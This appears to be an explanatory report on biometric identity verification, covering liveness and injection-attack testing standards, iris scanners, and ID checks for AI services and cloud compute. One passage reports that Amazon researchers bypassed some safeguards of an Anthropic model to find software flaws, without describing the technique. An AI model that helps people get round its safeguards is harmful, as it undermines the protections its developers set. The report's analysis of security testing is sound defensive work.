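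Identification from a retinal photograph resembles fingerprint matching. Software traces the blood vessels, marks the points where they branch or cross, and lines up the patterns from two photographs, often using the bright disc where the optic nerve leaves the eye. It then measures how many points coincide. The vessels lie inside the eye, so a passer-by can't photograph them from a distance, as they might a face. But diabetes and other diseases can change the pattern. A retinal photograph can also reveal such diseases, so a service that stored one would be keeping medical information about its users.

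Researchers have also trained generative models on retinal photographs, mostly to give medical software more training images without using patients' records. A generated retina is harder to present to a scanner than a generated iris, because a print is flat and the scanner is designed for an eye with a pupil, a lens and a curved surface behind them. An object with those features is possible, since eye doctors practise on model eyes with working optics.

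The LivDet-Iris error rates can't be used to predict whether retinal scanners would do better or worse, because the detectors learned from the texture of the iris and none of the fakes imitated a retina. To measure how well a retinal scanner resists generated images, a laboratory would have to run separate tests with files inserted behind the sensor and with physical eyes that carry a generated pattern.

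### World's Orb

The best-known dedicated iris scanner is the Orb, a metal sphere with a camera inside. Tools for Humanity makes it for World, a project formerly called Worldcoin. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is one of the founders. A user goes to an Orb and looks into it. The device takes near-infrared pictures of both eyes, checks whether the user is a living person, and computes iris codes. If the codes match nobody already enrolled, the user receives a World ID, a credential on their phone that lets them show a website that they are a unique human without giving their name.

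The Orb establishes that a person has not enrolled before, which doesn't require identifying them. This differs from the identity checks described so far, and a bank could not use the result to meet its KYC duties.

It also makes the matching harder. Ruta's selfie check only compares her face with her ID card, but the Orb has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. At a false match rate of one in a million, with ten million people enrolled, a newcomer would match about ten of them by chance, and the system would turn away nearly every honest applicant. It therefore needs a much stricter threshold, a better matcher or both eyes. If false matches on the two eyes are independent, the chance of matching a given stranger on both is one in a trillion, and the expected number of false matches per newcomer falls from ten to 0.00001.

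Tools for Humanity's publications on the Orb's resistance to fakes mostly describe its design. The Orb combines cameras for several kinds of light with other sensors, and neural networks on the device check for fakes. The company has released hardware designs and part of the software, so outsiders can examine them. Combining sensors is sensible, since an object that looks right to one camera may look wrong to another. But a description of the design doesn't give an error rate, and a buyer would still want to know how many fakes of each type a laboratory presented and how many the Orb accepted.

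Outside reviewers have concentrated on the code. The security firms Nethermind and Least Authority examined the project's cryptography and contracts in 2023, and Trail of Bits reviewed the Orb's software in a report published in 2024. Reviews like these can establish whether a device stores pictures it should delete or whether its keys are safe, which is important for privacy and capture integrity, but they don't measure how often the Orb would accept a false eye.

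Injection should be harder than in a selfie check because the operator controls the Orb. The weak point comes afterwards, when the World ID is on a phone that its owner could hand to somebody else. Any account that a real person has verified has the same problem.

Despite Altman's role in both organisations, OpenAI verifies users with an ID document and, on request, a selfie, not an eye scan. Anthropic does the same.

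## What test standards and certificates cover

Vendors of selfie checks often advertise their liveness detection as "certified", which usually means that an independent laboratory attacked one version of the product and it passed. In Biometric Update's *AI deepfakes push biometric industry toward measurable assurance*, Chris Allgrove of Ingenium, a British testing laboratory, complains that few people look closely at what a certificate shows.

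### Presentation attacks and laboratory levels

The usual reference is ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing how well systems detect presentation attacks. According to ISO (2023), it contains methods for measuring performance, rules for reporting results and a classification of known attacks. It covers only attacks at the camera, not the security of the whole system, so a product could do well in every test under it and still accept an injected video.

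The standard sets no pass mark. VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3* points out that it has no levels, although vendors often write as if it did. The levels come from the testing programme of iBeta, an American laboratory, which sorts fakes by the time, skill, equipment and money needed to make them.

Unidata's *iBeta Level 3 and the New Standards*, a vendor's blog post, describes the Level 1 test. Testers use simple fakes, such as printed photos, pictures on a phone screen and paper masks. They may spend about 8 hours on preparation and $30 on each attack, and they make about 150 attempts with each of six kinds of fake. To pass, the product has to stop every attempt and reject no more than 15% of genuine users. Level 2 allows more advanced fakes. Biometric Update's *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up* reports that iBeta added Level 3 in June 2025 for sophisticated,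 targeted attacks, starting with faces.

The 15% limit is generous enough that a vendor can get a perfect score on attack detection by setting a very strict threshold. If a customer later loosens the threshold because too many honest users are failing, the product is no longer running as the laboratory tested it.

### What zero successes can show

Vendors often report that no attack succeeded. Innovatrics says that its product caught all 1,500 fakes in iBeta's tests. FaceTec reports that none of 2,100 presentation attacks at Levels 1 and 2 succeeded, and that none of 48 injection attacks by the laboratory BixeLab did either.

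Such results call for the 3 ÷ n limit applied earlier to Idemia's test, which statisticians call the rule of three. To derive it, let p be the chance that a single attack succeeds, and set the chance that all n independent attempts fail to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The laboratory can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below this limit.

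| Test without a successful attack | Attempts | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| iBeta Level 1, one kind of fake | About 150 | 2% |
| iBeta Level 1, all six kinds | About 900 | 0.3% |
| Innovatrics, presentation attacks | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| FaceTec, presentation attacks | 2,100 | 0.14% |
| FaceTec, injection attacks | 48 | 6% |

These limits are probably too low, because attempts in a laboratory are rarely independent. If the 150 attempts with one kind of fake all used the same ten masks, they might provide little more evidence than ten independent trials, and the limit would be closer to 30% than 2%. The limits also don't apply to kinds of fake that the laboratory didn't try.

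### The European specification on injection attacks

In November 2024, CEN, the European standards committee, published CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, the first formal specification for testing defences against injection. It reuses a diagram from the ISO/IEC 30107 series that marks nine points where somebody can attack a biometric system. Of these points, the ISO series covers only the camera, while CEN/TS 18099 covers only the path the data take from the camera to the software that analyses the face.

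The specification distinguishes the attack method, the way false images get into the data, from the attack instrument, the false images themselves. A product can defend against an attack by blocking the method or recognising the instrument.

Carta describes a two-phase test in which testers look for an attack that works, then try to reproduce it. If they can, they score its difficulty based on the time, expertise and equipment involved, how much the attacker has to know about the product, and how hard it is to get hold of the product and the victim's biometric data. The evaluation levels are Basic, Substantial and High. In Biometric Update's sponsored post *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), iBeta's David Yambay puts the ceiling at about 39 points for Substantial and 49 for High.

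A product fails if a single reproducible attack scoring at or below the ceiling succeeds, however many others the product stopped, which makes the rule stricter than a percentage threshold. It is also looser, because attacks scoring above the ceiling don't count, even if they work every time. Carta calls the approach deterministic and adds that no system is invulnerable.

Ingenium's *Evaluation statement* (2025), a signed three-page result for a FaceTec product, shows what a High evaluation involves. The laboratory must use at least three attack methods and 15 kinds of false image, and spend 30 person-days. It must also run at least 300 genuine transactions, of which the product may reject no more than 15%. Ingenium spent 20 of the 30 days on active testing and the rest on planning, preparing the fakes and writing the report. It tried 15 kinds of false image, and none succeeded. Its breakdown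 by difficulty lists 20 types of attack, only two of them in the High class. The laboratory tested one software version on one model of Android phone, so the result is weaker evidence about the iPhone and browser versions.

CEN also excludes the implementation of cryptographic mechanisms, such as secure hardware. A High certificate therefore doesn't show that a product's signing keys are safe, even though signatures are among the best defences against injection.

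Laboratories and vendors number their levels differently, which makes certificates easy to misread:

| Label | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| iBeta Level 2, presentation attacks | More advanced physical fakes |
| iBeta Level 2, injection attacks | CEN Substantial |
| Ingenium Level 2, injection attacks | CEN High |
| "Level 5" in FaceTec's title for Ingenium's statement | The same CEN High result |

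Work on an international counterpart, ISO/IEC 25456, began in January 2025, according to Carta, the standard's editor. ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* lists it as a working draft, with the same exclusions as the European text. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that the draft builds on CEN/TS 18099, and that experts are discussing a minimum list of attack methods that every laboratory would have to try. iBeta expects publication in 2027. CEN approved the European text provisionally, for three years, and planned to ask its members after two, which is about now, whether to make it a full European standard.

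### The iProov evaluation

iProov (2026) announced in February that its selfie check, Dynamic Liveness, had passed a 40-day evaluation by Ingenium at Level 4, which is more demanding than CEN High. Ingenium could not get a single injection method to work. The company had already passed at CEN High in a test completed in September 2025, according to Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test*.

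The public account of the Level 4 test comes from iProov. Ingenium's statement on FaceTec is online, but no equivalent for iProov appears to be public. iProov (2026) writes that its evidence is published, but on the same page tells readers to contact the company for the laboratory's report.

The page explains the result more fully than the press release. The test covered at least three injection methods and 15 kinds of false image, but no method worked, so the laboratory never delivered the images. This is therefore evidence that the system blocked injection, but it doesn't measure how well the software would recognise a deepfake if somebody found a way in. iProov presents this as an advantage, which is partly fair, because stopping every injected image is better than judging each one. A cautious buyer would still want to know how well the software detects deepfakes.

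The rule of three doesn't help much here. iProov doesn't report the number of attempts. If each of the three methods counts as one trial, the rule gives an upper limit of 100% (3 ÷ 3), although the exact figure for so few trials is 63%. Counting every attempt would lower this limit but would be misleading, because a method that fails once because of a particular defence will fail again for the same reason.

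More fundamentally, the success rate of injection attacks can jump from close to zero to very high once somebody finds a working method, as with Nikon's signing flaw. The useful evidence is therefore how much skilled effort failed to find one. Forty days of work by a specialist laboratory is a lot, and should deter most fraudsters. That result is much less reassuring about a well-funded group that can spend a year on the problem, or about methods that Ingenium didn't test.

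iProov also reports that the check rejected 1.3% of genuine users, far below the 15% ceiling. If the laboratory ran the minimum of 300 transactions, that would be four rejections, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3.4%. This is still a good result, and it makes an extremely strict threshold an unlikely explanation for the clean score.

iProov holds a separate certificate for presentation attacks, issued by the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for passkeys. FIDO Alliance (2024) reports acceptance rates of 0.00% for presentation attacks and 0.021% for strangers who make no attempt at disguise, and a rejection rate of 0.14% for genuine users.

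### What the American rules require

NIST's SP 800-63-4, the 2025 rulebook by Temoshok and colleagues, sets numerical limits for most parts of a remote identity check:

| What the provider measures | Limit |
|---|---|
| Presentation attacks accepted | Below 7% |
| False matches between two people | 1 in 10,000 |
| Genuine pairs rejected by the matcher | 1 in 100 |
| Error rate for any demographic group | At most 25% worse than the overall rate |
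| False matches in a search for duplicate enrolments | 1 in 1,000 searches |
| Fraudulent documents accepted | 10% |
| Genuine documents rejected | 10% |
| Injected or forged media accepted | No limit |

The 7% limit applies to the share of impostor attacks that the whole check accepts, not to the attack acceptance rate (APCER) of liveness detection. A fake that passes liveness detection but fails the face match therefore counts as stopped. If liveness detection accepted 10% of masks and the matcher then rejected half of those, the whole check would accept 5%, which is within the limit. Providers must measure this share with tests that follow ISO/IEC 30107-3.

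A 7% limit on successful attacks is lenient for a service that allows several tries. It's also easy to show that a system meets it, since 43 attacks without a success are enough under the rule of three. iBeta requires zero successes in about 900 attempts, which is far stricter, although the fakes at Level 1 are simple.

The demographic rule limits how far any group's rejection rate can exceed the average. If the matcher rejects 0.6% of genuine pairs overall, it may reject no more than 0.75% for any group defined by sex, age or skin tone. Providers may not meet this limit by setting different thresholds for different groups.

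FIDO's figure of 0.021% for strangers is about twice NIST's limit of 0.01%. This doesn't show that iProov would exceed the limit, because an acceptance rate normally covers a whole transaction, which may include several attempts, while NIST's limit applies to single comparisons. But a buyer couldn't use the certificate to show that the product meets the limit.

Independent bodies have to test the matching and attack-detection software periodically, and providers have to publish at least a summary of how well their biometric systems perform. NIST requires the defences against injection described earlier and tests of forgery detection against available fakes, but it doesn't require a particular score. iProov's claim that organisations "must now prove resistance" to injected deepfakes therefore goes further than NIST's text. NIST also doesn't name a standard for the injection tests, so a provider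 could meet the requirement with a laboratory's CEN evaluation or with much weaker tests of its own. At NIST's lowest assurance level, a service may skip the biometric comparison.

### What the European rules require

TS 119 461, from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, covers identity checks by companies that issue electronic signatures and similar credentials. It lets providers choose their own error targets instead of setting common limits. An accredited laboratory must test their defences against both presentation and injection attacks every two years, with the first test before the end of 2026.

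Of ETSI's two levels, Baseline assumes moderately capable attackers and Extended assumes highly capable ones. According to Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes*, providers need high-level certification for both kinds of attack to reach Extended, which the EU requires for issuing credentials to its digital identity wallets.

ETSI requires users to show their identity document to the camera live, on video, because it considers a still photograph insufficient. The provider must check at least three security features, two of which must change appearance with the viewing angle, as a hologram does, and must limit the number of retries. Many ordinary selfie checks would not meet these requirements because they photograph each side of the document only once.

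The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) makes the ETSI text the reference standard for issuing qualified certificates, which support the EU's strongest electronic signatures, from 19 August 2027. Providers must use a risk analysis to set targets for false acceptance and false rejection in fully automated checks. These targets may be no looser than their targets for checks that combine software with human reviewers. Two providers could therefore have quite different error rates and both comply. ETSI is working on a successor, which was still a draft in July 2026, according to Innovatrics' *ETSI TS 119 461*.

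### Why certificates age

A laboratory can test a detector only with fakes that exist at the time. Detectors often do badly on the output of generators they have not been trained on, so a pass from 2025 is weak evidence that a detector will catch fakes from a generator released in 2026.

The difficulty scores change too. Suppose that in 2025 an attack needed rare expertise and scored 55 points, above the ceiling for High. By 2027 someone has packaged it as simple software, lowering its score to 45. A laboratory would now have to include the attack, and a product that didn't detect it would fail the evaluation. The product's 2025 certificate would look the same. Yambay considers the scoring system somewhat future-proof because attacks can be rescored, but this doesn't update certificates already issued.

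Products also change after they are tested. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* ties iProov's certificate to version 9.0.3 of its software. The laboratory finished its evaluation in June 2024, and the certificate runs until January 2028, about three and a half years later. Later updates may well have improved the product, but the test can't confirm that. ETSI's two-year cycle is more realistic, though image generators can change a lot even in two years.

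Some test results become outdated faster than others. Tests with paper masks and prints should stay informative for longer, because these attacks haven't improved much. iProov's Level 4 result doesn't depend on recognising synthetic faces, so a better image generator wouldn't directly weaken it, but a newly discovered flaw in a phone's operating system could suddenly do so.

### The UK's plan to test deepfake detectors

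Biometric Update reports that the UK intends to develop a framework for evaluating deepfake detectors, with consistent standards for comparing them. The article gives no timetable or pass mark. Deepfake detectors examine the images themselves, which injection testing can miss. Under CEN's rules, a product may pass by blocking every injection method, as iProov's did, without anyone measuring how it classifies a synthetic face.

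The value of such a framework will depend on the fakes in it. If vendors can train on the evaluators' generators, the scores will be too high, as the organisers' network showed in the 2023 iris competition. The evaluators would have to keep some generators secret, replace them often and publish a separate error rate for each.

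## Identity checks at AI services and cloud providers

Most people can use ChatGPT or Claude without showing anyone an ID. OpenAI and Anthropic ask only selected users for one, and they do so for different reasons:

| Reason for the check | Example | What the company needs to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted capabilities | Both companies check people who want fewer limits on cybersecurity work | Who the user is, and whether their work justifies the access |
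| Suspected misuse | Anthropic checks some accounts that show signs of fraud or abuse | Whether a real person will answer for the account |
| Appeals | Anthropic lets some users with flagged accounts verify themselves | Whether the flag was a mistake |
| Regional limits | OpenAI accepts IDs only from countries it supports | Which country issued the document |

In each case, liveness detection makes it harder to use somebody else's ID, but the company has to get most of what it wants to know from other evidence. Both companies have hired Persona, a San Francisco vendor, to run checks. The companies' general help pages on verification don't give an error rate or name a certificate.

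### Organisation verification at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI began checking the identity of some developers who use its API, the interface through which other software sends requests to its models. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), developers who verified an organisation with a government ID gained access to more advanced models. OpenAI explained that a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies. It had also announced that it would remove accounts from China and North Korea that it believed were being used for surveillance and influence operations.

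The company already used Persona to compare new users with more than 100 sanctions and warning lists. A sanctions list consists of names and personal details, so this screening doesn't need an image of the user's face. An ID check makes the screening more useful, because a user can otherwise type any name into a sign-up form.

OpenAI now separates identity verification, for people, from business verification, for companies. A business may have to supply its registered name and address, a tax or registration number and official documents. Depending on the product, OpenAI requires either kind of verification or both. Advertisers, for example, need only business verification.

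For identity checks, OpenAI accepts only a current physical ID with a clear portrait. It rejects scans, screenshots and digital IDs such as mobile driving licences. Excluding digital IDs makes sense for a check based on photographs. A digital licence can carry the issuer's digital signature, which would be better evidence than a photograph of a plastic card, but a photograph of a phone screen doesn't capture it.

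OpenAI has also tightened its limit on reusing an ID. In 2025 one ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, or about four a year. Now each person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block the access of anyone who tries to verify several. Somebody who wants a second verified account needs another person's ID. The rule also affects honest users, such as a freelance developer who administers accounts for two clients.

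A user who fails OpenAI's identity check keeps whatever access they had before. OpenAI doesn't manually override results or explain individual decisions, though some users may get another attempt or an appeal. These limits can affect legitimate users, because liveness checks reject some genuine people.

### Flagged accounts at Anthropic

Anthropic introduced identity checks in April 2026. A spokesperson said at the time that they applied to a small number of cases where activity suggested fraud or abuse (Business Today, 2026). In June, another spokesperson said the checks let users with flagged accounts appeal instead of being banned outright (SC Media, *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*, 2026).

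Anthropic's help page describes a wider set of uses. The company wrote there in June that users might see a request when they try to use certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. Miami Herald's *Anthropic doubles down on safety with Claude ID checks* pointed out that a routine check is not the same as an appeal. The spokespeople may have accurately described how Anthropic was using the checks at the time, but the help page is the better guide to what users can expect, especially since the company now also requires the check for its cybersecurity programme.

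PPC Land reports that Anthropic also published a revised privacy policy on 8 June, to take effect on 8 July. It applies to consumer accounts, not to business customers or developers on commercial terms. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes the section on verification data, which covers an image of the ID, the information on it, a photo or video of the user, "facial geometry templates" (the lists of numbers that a matcher compares) and the result of the check. Users objected to the policy mostly on privacy grounds and because of Persona's investors.

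In June, Anthropic's help page listed a phone or a computer with a camera among the things users should have ready. By late August it listed only a phone, without explanation. Phones and computers offer different protection against injection. By then Anthropic had also added business verification, which requires someone to supply the organisation's legal name, address and registration number as well as their own ID.

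A user who fails Anthropic's identity check gets several attempts. If those run out, they can fill in a form to have Anthropic review the case, which is more generous than OpenAI's rule. Persona holds the ID and selfie, and Anthropic's staff can view them in Persona's system when they review an appeal. Anthropic may still ban a verified user who breaks its policies. A banned user can log in to appeal, export their data or delete the account.

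Anthropic checks age separately from identity. Claude is only for adults, and the company disables accounts that seem to belong to minors. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the user can then have their age checked through Yoti with an ID, a digital ID app or a selfie from which software estimates their age. Yoti tells Anthropic only whether the user passed. The selfie option can restore an account without establishing who the person is, so it isn't an identity check in the sense used here.

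### Access to cybersecurity capabilities

A request to find a software flaw can be worded identically whether the sender wants to fix the flaw or exploit it. AI companies therefore train their models to refuse some of these requests and block others with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests. These limits also obstruct professionals who defend computer systems, so both companies now relax them for customers who have passed a check.

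OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April it added a model with fewer restrictions for approved users and planned to admit thousands of people and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October.

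| Tier | Open to | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking of flaws and fixes |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved businesses, with a few exceptions | Advanced, authorised security assessments |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Similar to Daybreak Blue |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 people each | Authorised attacks on systems, to test them |
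| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 people each | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires individuals applying for Defense Access to show a physical ID, take a selfie on request and describe their security work. An organisation that wants Red Team Access also needs outside evidence, such as an accreditation for its testing firm or professional certificates for its staff. It has to attest that it runs background checks, controls its employees' devices and limits where its computers can send data. The program aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks. It sets no target for Specialized Access, which Anthropic reviews with the US government.

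Anthropic may refuse an organisation even when its identity is clear. Anthropic's reasons include the applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone diverts the capability to another use, and the risk that a government could compel the applicant to share access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A selfie does not help with these judgements, which concern what may happen after the check.

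OpenAI has gone further to protect individual accounts after approval. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported in July that individual members would need a passkey on a physical device from 1 September 2026. According to OpenAI's help page, existing members have until 1 October.

A passkey replaces a password with a private key on the user's device. At each login the device signs a new random number from the server, as in attestation, so there is no password to steal. A password manager can copy ordinary passkeys between a person's devices. OpenAI therefore requires at least one passkey that stays on a separate physical key, which must supply a signed statement of its model when the user registers it.

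The ID check links a person to the account once, and the passkey makes it likely that whoever logs in later holds the same physical key. A member who turns off the extra security loses the approval and has to verify their identity again. OpenAI also removed access from some Daybreak Blue users because of a technical fault in its verification process, and asked them to reapply.

### Customers of the large cloud platforms

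Many businesses use these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft rather than directly through the developer. If the developer checked only its direct customers, someone it had refused could try again through a cloud account.

Anthropic therefore vets cloud customers itself. Applicants create an Anthropic account, run a command in their cloud account to prove that they administer it, and then apply through the same portal as everybody else. The command doesn't identify them, so they still have to verify themselves or their business. An applicant can link up to ten Amazon accounts or Google projects without applying separately for each. OpenAI likewise requires its own approval for Daybreak customers who come through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models.

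Approval depends on monitoring as well as identity. On one Google platform, customers must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model they use. Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, and the Cyber Verification Program is open there only to organisations that Anthropic has exempted from its usual data retention rules.

### Customers who rent computing power

None of this applies to a customer who rents chips from a cloud company to train or run their own model. No AI developer is involved, so only the cloud company can ask who the customer is.

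In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud providers to check the identities of customers who use large amounts of computing power. Export controls already limited sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese firm could rent similar chips over the internet. Egan and Heim argued that controlling rented computing power would also be more precise than controlling sales, because a provider can limit a customer's use or cut off access at any time, while a sold chip is hard to recall. They wanted the threshold for computing use set high enough to spare ordinary customers, with the government adjusting it as the technology changed. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report the risky ones.

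In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud providers, and foreign firms that resell their services, to run a customer identification programme. Providers would have had to collect details such as names, addresses, payment sources and IP addresses, and verify the identity of foreign customers and of the people who ultimately own the accounts. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

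The two parts rested on different presidential orders. The customer checks came from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, and the reports on AI training from President Biden's order of October 2023. The latter set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations for such a model. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations per second, would take about 116 days to reach it:

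10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, before the department had finalised the rule. The revocation removed the basis for the reporting part but left in place the 2021 order behind the customer checks. The proposal was by then a year old and still not law, and US cloud companies had no general duty to verify their customers' IDs, although sanctions and export rules still barred them from serving some customers.

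Liveness detection would matter less here than in a check on a chatbot user. A customer who can pay for 10,000 chips is almost certainly a company, and the real director of a shell company would pass a selfie check. It is more useful to know who owns the company and who pays its bills, which is why the proposed rule covered both. A customer could also split the work among several providers, each of which would see only its own share.

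### The order that shut two models off for everyone

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

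Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, but left its other models running. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, says that cutting off all users was the only way to ensure compliance. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

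The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic argued that this was a minor failure because several weaker models could find the same flaws. The letter gave no details of the government's concern, so the public account of the dispute comes mostly from Anthropic. The company still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests.

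On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

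Anthropic already had an identity check in June, but it covered only selected users. The company said the order recalled a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If Anthropic had extended the check to everyone overnight and 100 million people had tried to verify themselves, 2.8 million honest users would have failed the liveness step on their first attempt. This assumes the 2.8% rejection rate that Howard and colleagues estimated for automatic selfies in good light. A document check that only just met NIST's limit would have rejected up to 10 million genuine IDs.

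Anthropic published the new privacy policy four days before the order, so the order didn't cause it, and the company says the policy is unrelated to its newest models.

### Why nationality is a question for the document

Even a perfect version of the usual check might not have shown whether a customer was a foreign national, which is what the government wanted to know. Suppose Ruta is a Lithuanian citizen who lives in Chicago and has an Illinois driving licence. She photographs the licence and takes a selfie. The licence is genuine, her face matches it, she is alive and in front of the camera, and the images come from her phone. The service has correctly answered all four questions from the start of this report, but it still doesn't know that she is a foreign national.

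Nothing about her face could tell it. Liveness detection compares a live face with a false one, and a live Lithuanian gives the same result as a live American. Nationality is a legal status, so the service has to read it from a document that records it, and the IDs that AI companies accept differ in this respect:

| Document | What it tells the service about nationality |
|---|---|
| Passport | States the holder's nationality |
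| National identity card | Often states it, but some countries also issue cards to foreign residents |
| Driving licence | Usually nothing, since foreign residents can hold one |
| Residence permit or US work permit card | The holder is a foreign national in the country that issued it |

A service that had to enforce the June order would therefore need to require passports or similar proof, which many Americans don't have readily available. Even a foreign passport wouldn't always be enough, because its holder may have a second passport and not show it. US export rules also ordinarily treat permanent residents like citizens, so a service applying those rules would need to know Ruta's immigration status.

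Liveness detection still has an indirect role. If Ruta held up an American friend's passport, the face match should stop her. If she also used a synthetic video of the friend's face, liveness detection or capture integrity would have to stop her. Neither would help against a forged American passport with her own portrait on it, because the selfie would be live and would match the portrait. Only the document check could catch the forgery, and NIST's rules allow that check to accept one fraudulent document in ten. At that rate, 100 of every 1,000 such forgeries would pass the document check, and the liveness and matching steps would not be expected to stop them.

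An identity document also doesn't show where its holder is. OpenAI accepts IDs only from countries it supports, but a user with a French passport may live anywhere. To enforce a limit based on location, a service needs other evidence, such as the user's IP address, which can also mislead. The June order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, so a user's location wouldn't have shown whether the order covered them.

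Identity checks are harder still for business accounts, because an administrator may verify the company and show their own ID, after which hundreds of employees use the model through the same account. Other users may not log in to the AI service. Greenberg Traurig warns that a foreign employee could reach a controlled model indirectly, through a sales tool or an automated agent that passes requests to it, and advises companies to work out which of their staff and systems can do so. The AI provider may know one administrator's nationality, but only the employer is in a position to know the other users' nationalities.

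## What a passed check tells an AI provider

When Ruta passes an identity check, the vendor reports to the AI company that she is verified. The company would like to conclude that Ruta is the person using the account, but that depends on three claims:

1. A live person was in front of the camera during the check.
2. That person is the one on the document, and the document is genuine.
3. That person is the one who uses the account afterwards.

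Liveness detection tests only whether a live person was there. It also depends on capture integrity, because an injected recording of a real person may look entirely alive. The document check and the face match connect the person to the ID. An ordinary check doesn't show who uses the account later, because it ends before the use begins.

In a February article, Persona (2026), the vendor that OpenAI and Anthropic have both hired, describes fraudsters who put their own faces on government IDs and then take the selfie themselves. Only the document check can catch this. Persona also describes fraudsters who hire somebody to complete the check and then take over the account. If the hired person uses their own ID, everything in the check is genuine, so better liveness detection cannot stop this use of a borrowed identity.

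### How many fraudulent applicants get through

Suppose a million people apply, and 1% of them are attackers with false faces. The check accepts 5% of attacks and rejects 2% of genuine users.

| | Applicants | Passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 |
| Genuine users | 990,000 | 970,200 | 19,800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 970,700 | 29,300 |

Of the people who pass, 500 ÷ 970,700, or about 0.05%, are attackers. In general, if f is the share of applicants who are attackers, a the share of attacks accepted and r the share of genuine users rejected:

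share of passes that are fraudulent = f × a ÷ (f × a + (1 − f) × (1 − r))

OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages give no error rates, so the 5% and 2% are assumptions. Some products in the Homeland Security tests did better than those rates, and many did worse.

The 0.05% is low largely because the example assumes that only 1% of applicants are attackers. A genuine user is about 20 times as likely to pass as an attacker (98% against 5%), so a pass cuts the odds of fraud about 20-fold, whatever they were before. Anthropic runs some of its checks on accounts that already show signs of fraud. If 30% of those accounts belonged to attackers, about 2.1% of passes would be fraudulent, roughly 40 times the share in the first example.

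Failing the check also means different things in the two groups. In the first example, two-thirds of the people rejected are genuine, so a company that banned everyone who failed would ban two honest users for every attacker. In the flagged group, 95% of those rejected are attackers. A service that checks everybody would wrongly reject 20,000 of every million genuine applicants.

### Retries and reused documents

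These figures assume one attempt each. Allowing three changes them by an amount that depends on how closely the attempts resemble one another:

| Attempts allowed | Attackers who pass | Genuine users rejected | Share of passes that are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 2% | 0.05% |
| Three, fully independent | 14.3% | 0.0008% | 0.14% |
| Three, with the same result each time | 5% | 2% | 0.05% |

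Real attempts fall somewhere in between. Anthropic says users can fix most failures by retaking the photo in better light or with a different ID. But retrying doesn't help someone whose old phone has a poor camera or whose face the detector consistently misjudges.

An attacker's chance of passing on a retry depends on what they do after a failure. The same fake will probably get a similar score the second time. An attacker who changes the fake after each rejection may do better than if the attempts were independent, because they learn from each result. Providers therefore have good reason to allow few attempts and to avoid telling rejected users exactly which test they failed, although vague rejections also frustrate honest users.

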